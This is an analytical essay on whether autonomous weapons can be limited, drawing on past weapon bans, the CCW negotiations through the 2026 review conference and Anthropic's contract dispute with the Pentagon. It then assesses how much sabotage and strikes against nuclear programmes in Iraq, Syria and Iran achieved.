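In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the treaties of this century. They count a limit as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke it. They argue that success depends on whether states want the limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

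A state deciding whether to give up a weapon weighs its military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives such a decisive advantage. Chemical weapons are also useful, because the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. Most states have still decided that this advantage isn't worth the suffering or the risk that the enemy will retaliate with gas.

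Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- States agree clearly on what they may and may not do.
- Their armed forces can obey the limit in practice.
- Each state can tell whether the others are complying.
- Only a few states need to cooperate.

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This suggests that most proposals on autonomous weapons, which would limit targets, areas and duration, are less likely to succeed than a complete ban. Complicated rules did work in the Cold War missile treaties, but those treaties had only two main parties and covered peacetime stocks, so no one had to follow the rules in combat.

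They also find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little or no difference to whether states show restraint. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Fear that the enemy will respond in kind has restrained armies more than the law has.

Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, lists six properties that affect whether states can regulate a weapon. Regulation is harder if the weapon is effective, if armies already use it widely, or if it causes wounds that military hospitals know how to treat. It is easier if the weapon is notorious. Novelty has sometimes made regulation easier and sometimes harder. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that could disrupt the existing order, but Watts finds that they rarely succeed.

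The table applies these criteria to four earlier cases and to autonomous weapons. The ratings are rough judgements, and Watts might disagree with some of them.

| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Biological weapons | Submarines against merchant ships | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Low | Moderate | Uncertain | High | Probably high |
| Novelty | New | Old | Old idea, newer science | New | New |
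| Deployment | Almost none | Very wide | Little | Wide | Limited but growing |
| Treatable wounds | No | Partly | Often not | Mostly | Mostly |
| Disruptiveness | Low | Low | High | High | Possibly high |
| Notoriety | High | High | High | High | High |

By these criteria, autonomous weapons look more like submarines than like blinding lasers, which campaigners often cite as the model for a ban.

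### Four earlier limits

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held well, although Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Armies gave up very little by accepting the ban. They may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people only temporarily and so have a similar effect in battle. Almost no army had blinding lasers in service, so few officers had a reason to defend them. The ban shows that states will give up a weapon they hardly need, but it is weak evidence that they would give up one they want.

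Anti-personnel mines are a better test because armies around the world already used them. In 1996 CCW members could agree only on partial restrictions. Canada and a coalition of campaigners then moved the negotiations outside the CCW, and in December 1997 more than 120 states signed a complete ban. States seem to have accepted the ban because mines were notorious for killing and maiming civilians for decades after wars ended. The drafters also chose a simple rule, "never under any circumstances to use", and put the complicated exceptions into the definitions. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

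The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a clear rule and the support of both superpowers, but no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

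Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If cheating took that long to discover, then under the repeated game's illustrative payoffs, with one period per year, states would continue to show restraint only if each valued next year's payoff at least about 95 per cent as much as this year's. Software for autonomous weapons may be even easier to hide than a germ laboratory, because developers can work on it in any office and an accident would not cause an outbreak that exposes the work.

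The limits on submarines failed mainly because navies could not obey them without losing most of the weapon's value. Under rules that the main naval powers reaffirmed in 1930 and 1936, a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine had no room for the crew, and on the surface it was an easy target for an armed merchant ship. Germany soon abandoned the rules in the Second World War, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A requirement for human approval could fail for the same reason if jamming cuts the radio link or the enemy's weapons react faster than a person can.

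Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked better. This is doubtful for submarines. At a 1921 conference in Washington, Britain proposed abolishing them, but France refused because submarines were more useful to a weaker navy.

Restraint in bombing cities collapsed partly by accident. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would do the same to Germany. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. Autonomous weapons would create many more opportunities for such mistakes, and the country attacked might find it hard to believe that the attack was an accident.

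### Leaving the landmine treaty

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which has laid very large numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine, which remains a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow suspension or let a state complete a withdrawal while it is at war.

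The mines had changed little since these countries joined the treaty. Russia had never joined, so its neighbours had accepted a limit that their most likely enemy did not share. That was an acceptable risk while an invasion seemed unlikely. The desirability of a limit can therefore disappear within a few years, even for a weapon with a terrible reputation, when a state feels threatened by a rival that has kept the weapon.

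About 160 states stayed in the treaty, however, and the five that left gave the required six months' notice, so their neighbours learned of the withdrawals from an official document rather than from a defector. The treaty also caused some delay in rearming after they left. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines and had to start buying or making new ones. To rearm, a state that left an agreement on autonomous weapons might only need to reinstall software, unless the agreement had also made it give up hardware or training.

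### What these comparisons cannot show

Four cases are too few to establish which criteria matter. Six yes-or-no criteria allow 64 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Scharre and Lamberth examine many more cases, including failures, but these come from very different periods and kinds of war.

Hindsight also affects ratings of military value. Researchers who know that armies gave up blinding lasers and navies kept submarines will find it easy to call the lasers useless and the submarines indispensable. The claim that states keep weapons with high military value then becomes nearly circular. In 1915 many generals would have overrated poison gas, and today's estimates for autonomous weapons could be too high or too low.

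A treaty can appear successful while a party is secretly cheating. In 1988 a researcher might have listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the treaties that worked, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Some states may also have signed a ban because they had already decided not to buy the weapon. In that case the treaty did not delay anything, even if every party has complied.

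None of the four weapons could gain a forbidden ability through a software update, either. The cases are much more useful as warnings about what can go wrong than for estimating how likely a limit on autonomous weapons would be to hold.

### Twelve years of talks

Members of the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2016 they set up the group of experts that now drafts the text, and it first met in 2017. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reported that the United States and Russia blocked an attempt to move towards binding limits in August 2018. In December 2021 the American official Josh Dorosin told a meeting in Geneva that a non-binding code of conduct would be the best way forward, according to SpaceWar. American opposition to a treaty has therefore spanned several administrations of both parties.

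In 2023 the members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which postponed the argument over whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how support for starting negotiations grew. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin them, and a year later more than 70 countries took that view.

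The United States moved in the opposite direction. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters during the group's final session in September 2026 that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the removal of several safeguards in a closed meeting on the last day. One of these safeguards required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

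In the autonomous weapons talks, the consensus rule mostly helped the countries that could afford to have ten people edit a document late into the day, though it is meant to protect small countries from large ones.

### Votes, declarations and summits

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution calling for urgent action on autonomous weapons (KSL, *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*). The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. By November 2025 the United States had joined Russia in opposing two broader resolutions on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

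On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

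In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as an alternative to a treaty. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no means of verification. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text did not.

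The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits began in the same month and have since lost support. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 summit's document and more than 60 for the 2024 one. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its document at first. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsing countries. The United States and China both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third.

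The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the Spanish summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved quickly. The documents required so little that signing one should hardly have weakened an army, so the falling numbers may reflect wider political quarrels more than a judgement about military risk. RSIS also points to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland.

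The most notable agreement between the two leading powers was much narrower. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement met several of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions, since it had a simple rule and only two parties. It also required almost no sacrifice, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. But neither side can verify that the other is complying, and the statement does not mention AI that warns a president of an attack, which could influence the decision just as much.

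Even this idea has not spread far. RSIS notes that all the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still urging the United States and China to talk about military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

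### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty hoped that the seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, would start formal negotiations. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Their proposal left negotiators to decide what to ban or restrict (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028.

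The United States responded with a working paper on 4 November, in which it proposed that the expert group spend five more years on an explicitly non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

Around the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The coalition also says that 130 countries support a treaty in principle. These figures don't conflict with each other or with the 163 votes in New York, because they measure different things. The General Assembly resolution asked only for "an instrument", so a country could vote for it while hoping for voluntary guidelines. The count of 98 is probably the best measure of support for binding rules in Geneva, although it includes states that were only open to the idea.

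The number hardly mattered under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the week, drawing partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, every important part of the mandate was in square brackets, which mark disagreement between states. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any kind of negotiations.

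The treaty's supporters made their largest concessions after midnight. First they replaced the promised protocol with an instrument that would have both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three both were gone, and the expert group's task was to "elaborate" an instrument.

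The group will do this in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The 128 members will have to agree by consensus on which to adopt, so any one of them can still block a protocol.

Reactions to the result differed. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni told AFP the process should work out which weapons international law already forbids and which can merely be regulated. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to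 regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who said that military powers had put up many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

Løvold concludes that the United States and Russia got what they wanted. This slightly overstates the American success, since the United States asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result and got neither. The expert group must also now produce an instrument, whereas before it had to list elements of one. But the countries that wanted delay conceded much less than those that wanted a treaty.

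Some of the treaty's supporters may now take the negotiations elsewhere, as happened with mines. They could then write a strong text that Russia and the United States couldn't veto, but those two countries probably wouldn't join. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban succeeds if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a majority of states negotiated through the General Assembly, still has no nuclear-armed members. A treaty of this kind might stigmatise autonomous weapons and stop some smaller armies from buying them, but it would do little about the competition between the largest armies.

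### What each camp wants

The United States maintains that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. In its November paper it argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratified it and states that did not. It also said that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians.

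The point about updating has some historical support. Scharre and Lamberth describe how delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas-filled projectiles but not gas released from canisters, a gap Germany used in the First World War. Their finding that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding also seems to favour the American position, but if a binding text would restrain armies no more than a voluntary one, the United States would lose little by accepting it. Its determined opposition suggests that American officials expect a treaty to constrain them, perhaps through their own lawyers or through allies who refuse to take part in forbidden operations.

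The claim that autonomous weapons are accurate is strongest for a weapon that recognises a tank better than a frightened soldier can. It doesn't cover the danger that two accurate systems will start a war by reacting to each other.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient and argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Drones are central to its war with Ukraine, so it has a reason to avoid new limits on its own weapons, but also a reason to want limits on Ukraine's. Israel opposes binding rules as well.

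The treaty's supporters reply that the laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. The humanitarian groups also want rules before the weapons become too common to restrict, which fits Watts's finding that weapons already in wide use are hard to regulate.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it described the "unacceptable" kind as lethal, free of human intervention throughout its mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that armies want. China would leave other autonomous weapons to existing law and national measures, and Amnesty International groups it with the United States, Russia and India as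 countries that prefer this approach.

China nevertheless did not join the five countries that voted against negotiations in October 2026. It may sincerely fear weapons that nobody can stop. It may also have noticed that it can look cooperative without giving anything up as long as Russia and the United States block negotiations. We could tell which motive matters more only if those two countries accepted a text.

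### Whether the talks have slowed anything

There is no good evidence that diplomacy has delayed any autonomous weapon. During the years of talks, loitering munitions spread to many countries and the Pentagon requested tens of billions of dollars for drones and autonomy. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Unreliable software, jamming and generals' reluctance to trust machines could each explain the limited deployment, even if the Geneva talks had no effect.

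The talks may have had smaller effects. Officials in most countries now feel obliged to say that people remain responsible for attacks, and a company or officer who objects to a weapon can cite that statement. The Political Declaration may also have encouraged some of the governments that endorsed it to test their systems for longer. But nobody has published a comparison of testing times before and after it, and many of these governments might have run the same tests anyway.

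National rules could matter more, because a government can enforce them on its own army, but those in the United States may become weaker. 谭 reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version. Several provisions of the existing directive resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva.

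Even if everything goes well, a binding limit is years away. The expert group will finish in 2028. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after it was adopted, and a similar wait would bring the first binding rules in about 2031. In the meantime, states could deploy the weapons and come to depend on them.

The prospect of a ban could also make armies hurry to field weapons before the rules take effect. There is little sign of this so far, probably because no major military power expects a ban it has not agreed to.

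### When a supplier refuses

Companies that make the technology can also restrain its use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Its terms excluded using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

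Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to run them, and said that the company had offered to help improve its reliability. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign enemies. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

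The department argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful military tools. This is a serious argument, since few people would want a company to choose a country's wars. But a supplier can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, as an engine maker might refuse to sell a car engine for use in an aircraft.

The refusal probably did very little to slow the development of autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Under the published terms, the department would not use OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could weaken this limit by loosening the directive. In addition, many autonomous drones rely on small, specialised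 vision software from other companies and do not need a large language model.

A refusal works only if every capable supplier joins in. If five companies could provide a system and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent. If the government's threats reduce each company's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3 per cent. A unanimous refusal is more likely for the most advanced systems, which few companies can build.

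American companies that refuse also have no assurance that their Chinese or Russian counterparts will do the same, so their restraint lacks the reciprocity that Scharre and Lamberth consider essential. An official who believes that a rival's companies are cooperating fully will see their refusal as a reason to find another supplier.

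## What past sabotage and attacks on weapons programmes achieved

A government that cannot get its rivals to accept limits may try to slow them by sabotage or attack. The best-studied cases involve nuclear programmes, which states have sabotaged and attacked since the Second World War. Specialists use the term counterproliferation for force or covert action meant to stop or delay another state's weapons programme. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes it as a third option for governments that find diplomacy ineffective and war unwise.

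### The comparative record

The record includes 16 attacks on nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Syria and German-occupied Norway between 1942 and 2007, some in peacetime and some during wars. Peacetime attacks seem to have delayed the target's programme slightly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important buildings were.

The most useful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, probably because a young programme has few sites and little material in reserve. But early attacks are also the hardest to justify, because the threat is still distant and the target may not have decided to build a bomb.

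Israel's 2007 attack on Syria is probably the clearest success. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and nobody has shown that Syria built another. Few other programmes would be as easy to stop, because Syria had only one such reactor, depended on a foreign supplier and was soon in a civil war.

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compares military pressure with other policies towards states that were seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. The study records which of ten policies each state faced each year, and whether its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium grew or shrank the following year. The table gives the raw frequencies for three coercive policies, without adjusting for the other policies.

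| Policy | Plants shrank, without the policy | Plants shrank, with it | Plants grew, without it | Plants grew, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Explicit military threats | 8.1% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Military confrontations | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | Over 16% |

Confrontations made weapons programmes more likely both to grow and to shrink, but growth remained much more common. Lasting cooperation had better results. Agreements on civilian nuclear energy were associated with a rise in the likelihood of shrinkage from 5 per cent to over 12 per cent, and limited defence agreements with a rise from 6 per cent to over 13 per cent. Neither was associated with more growth. Foreign aid did not help. Petrovics concludes that lasting commitments to cooperate work best and that coercion carries the greatest risk of making a state speed up its programme.

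The figure for military threats is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only 26 cases, each one country in one year, and plants grew after 6 of them. At the rate for unthreatened states, plants would have grown after about 4. If the cases were independent and followed that rate, chance alone would produce 6 or more about one time in six.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments threaten the programmes that alarm them most, which may be about to grow anyway, and they sign nuclear agreements with states that may already be losing interest in a bomb. Looking at plants in the following year does not solve this problem. The measure also leaves out reactors, so the destruction of the Syrian reactor would not count as a reduction.

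Horschig notes that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not been effective in stopping active ones.

### Programmes that fail on their own

Nuclear programmes often fail without any attack, which makes it even harder to estimate how much delay an attack caused. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten projects that started later, six had failed by 2012, three had succeeded after about 17 years on average, and Iran's was unresolved.

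Hymans attributes the failures of recent nuclear weapons programmes partly to export controls and inspections but mostly to bad management. Building a bomb takes many scientists who cooperate and report problems honestly, but the rulers of most recent would-be nuclear states have relied on fear and political loyalty. Libya bought nuclear equipment from the smuggler A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

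Official forecasts can be a misleading baseline for measuring how long an attack delayed a weapons programme. According to most American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s, Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2000. Forecasters then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. An attacker who measured success against the first forecast could have claimed a delay of many years without having done anything.

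An attack achieves less if the programme would probably have failed anyway. Suppose a programme has a one-in-three chance of ever producing a bomb and would need 17 years to do so. Over the next 25 years, its enemy would face a nuclear-armed rival for 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7 years, on average. An attack that delays the programme by two years reduces this to 2 years, a difference of only eight months. If the attack also unites the scientists behind their government and raises the chance of success above 44 per cent, the enemy ends up worse off than if it had not attacked.

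Hymans thinks attacks do have this effect, and recommends leaving badly run programmes to fail under their own leaders. This advice is hard to follow because a government can't be sure in advance that its rival will fail. Sabotage and supply controls may also have caused some of the failures that look like mismanagement, for instance by making leaders suspicious of their own scientists.

### Osirak

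In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Two years earlier, Israeli agents had damaged the reactor's cores while they awaited shipment in France, but repairs took only six months.

The raid did close off one route to a bomb. France first said it was willing to rebuild the reactor, but planned to withhold weapons-grade fuel. A later French agreement with Iraq did not provide for rebuilding it. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

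Hymans, by contrast, argues that the raid turned Saddam Hussein's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. Saddam had put his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest, but immediately after the raid he released Jafar and put him back in charge. The attack also stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while the project went well.

Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to take a harder technical route.

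According to an often-repeated estimate, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from about 400 scientists and a budget of $400 million before the raid to about 7,000 people and $10 billion. The spending figure is doubtful. Hymans puts the cost of ten years' work at $1 billion, so the size of the increase depends heavily on what one counts. The raid also may not have caused all of the growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb.

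The extra effort also produced little. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over in the mid-1980s, set scientists against each other and imposed impossible deadlines. Iraq was trying to build centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long it would take to get the first machine working. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The machine's costly rotor cracked on its first test run. By 1991 Iraq had not made any weapons-grade uranium.

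Nobody can say how much the raid delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. It led Iraq to replace a visible project, on a site open to French technicians and international inspectors, with a larger one that it mostly hid. French critics of the raid also maintained that the reactor could not have served a weapons programme. If they were right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was of little use for making a bomb and gave Iraq a reason to look for a better method.

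American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, according to Hymans. After the war, inspectors found many large secret facilities and dismantled the programme. Iraq accepted the inspectors' powers only because it had lost, so their success is weak evidence of what inspectors could do in an undefeated country.

### Stuxnet and the covert campaign against Iran

Covert sabotage can succeed in at least three ways. It may delay the programme, strengthen the attacker's position in negotiations, or help persuade the target to accept limits. Delay is the easiest of these to estimate, though its length is unclear even in the best-known case.

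The Stuxnet worm was mainly active at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant between June 2009 and May 2010, according to Roscini (2014), in *Cyber operations as nuclear counterproliferation measures*. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of Natanz's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, observed the change, but Roscini notes that it remains unclear how many of the machines the worm damaged and how many broke down on their own.

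The IAEA's measurements imply that total output at Natanz still rose, from roughly 85 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month for most of 2009 to about 120 kilograms a month in 2010. Fewer than half of the installed centrifuges had been enriching uranium, so Iran could switch on others and improve how the machines ran.

Output might have risen faster without the worm, so rising output does not prove that the worm failed. If about 3,900 machines were working and the 1,000 lost ones would have worked equally well, Natanz could have produced about a quarter more with them. The losses would then have stretched a year's enrichment to about 15 months, a delay of three months. A confidential study that circulated in American national laboratories put the delay at one to two years. The larger figure could be right if Iran also lost time looking for faults and installing machines more cautiously,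 or if its engineers came to doubt their own designs, which is the effect that Vićić and colleagues model.

Iran did not give up or slow its expansion. By the time it agreed to limits in 2015, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, including some at Fordow, inside a mountain. It also developed its own ability to attack computers. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that disabled tens of thousands of machines at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Sabotage also gave Iran a public reason to distrust inspectors. In 2012 the head of its nuclear agency, who had survived an assassination attempt, said that "terrorists and saboteurs" had infiltrated the IAEA.

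The later campaign had a similar result. Horschig lists killings of nuclear scientists in 2010, 2012 and 2020, as well as attacks on sites linked to the nuclear and missile programmes, most of them allegedly by Israel. In April 2021, days after an explosion cut power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran appears to have sped up enrichment in response to sabotage, although it was also trying to gain leverage in talks with the United States.

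The argument for the covert campaign is that it gave sanctions and diplomacy time to work and made Israel less likely to bomb Iran before 2015. This is reasonable, but Iran was losing much of its oil income to sanctions in the same years, so the effect of sabotage is impossible to isolate.

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. The reduction was roughly 13 times the number it lost around the time of Stuxnet, and inspectors could confirm it. American officials estimated that the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The agreement achieved much more than Stuxnet while it lasted, but it ended because the United States changed its policy and left in 2018. Iran expanded its programme after sanctions returned.

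### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had several sites, one of them deep underground, and could make its own centrifuges.

Official estimates of the damage varied widely. The first was an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several later ones. Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials had a lower figure in mind than the one their government gave publicly.

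| Who made the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | A delay of "many years" |
| Israeli officials, according to CNN | Summer 2025 | A delay of two years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |

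Some of these people had political reasons to make the delay sound long, but they were also measuring different things. Restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding an industry, and a country that already has highly enriched uranium may be able to make a bomb without rebuilding the industry.

American intelligence later settled on a narrower range of estimates. Before the strikes, analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year, according to Middle East Eye (2026). By these estimates, the strikes added about six months.

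Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the estimate had not changed since the previous summer, despite two months of a second war. That war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attackers focused on conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several important nuclear facilities. The White House still maintained that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, according to JNS (2026).

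Critics can say the unchanged estimate shows that two more months of bombing achieved nothing against the nuclear programme, and supporters can reply that it shows Iran had made no progress in almost a year. If Iran had been rushing towards a bomb in June 2025, it could have had one between September and December that year. In May 2026 it still needed until at least February 2027, and perhaps until May. Assuming Iran had been rushing, the total delay is 14 to 20 months, close to the Pentagon's estimate.

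The assumption is doubtful, however, because American intelligence publicly judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If that was correct, the strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build one once it decided to, but did not delay a bomb already under way. They may also have made Iran more likely to decide to build one.

Iran's most important asset, its highly enriched uranium, probably survived the American strikes. The Week's *Iran nukes program set back months, early intel suggests* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran had moved at least some of it beforehand. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if enriched further. In its September 2026 report, the IAEA could not establish how much remained or where it was, according to EconoTimes'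 *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, had said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan.

The strikes also badly weakened inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later they still had not seen it. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

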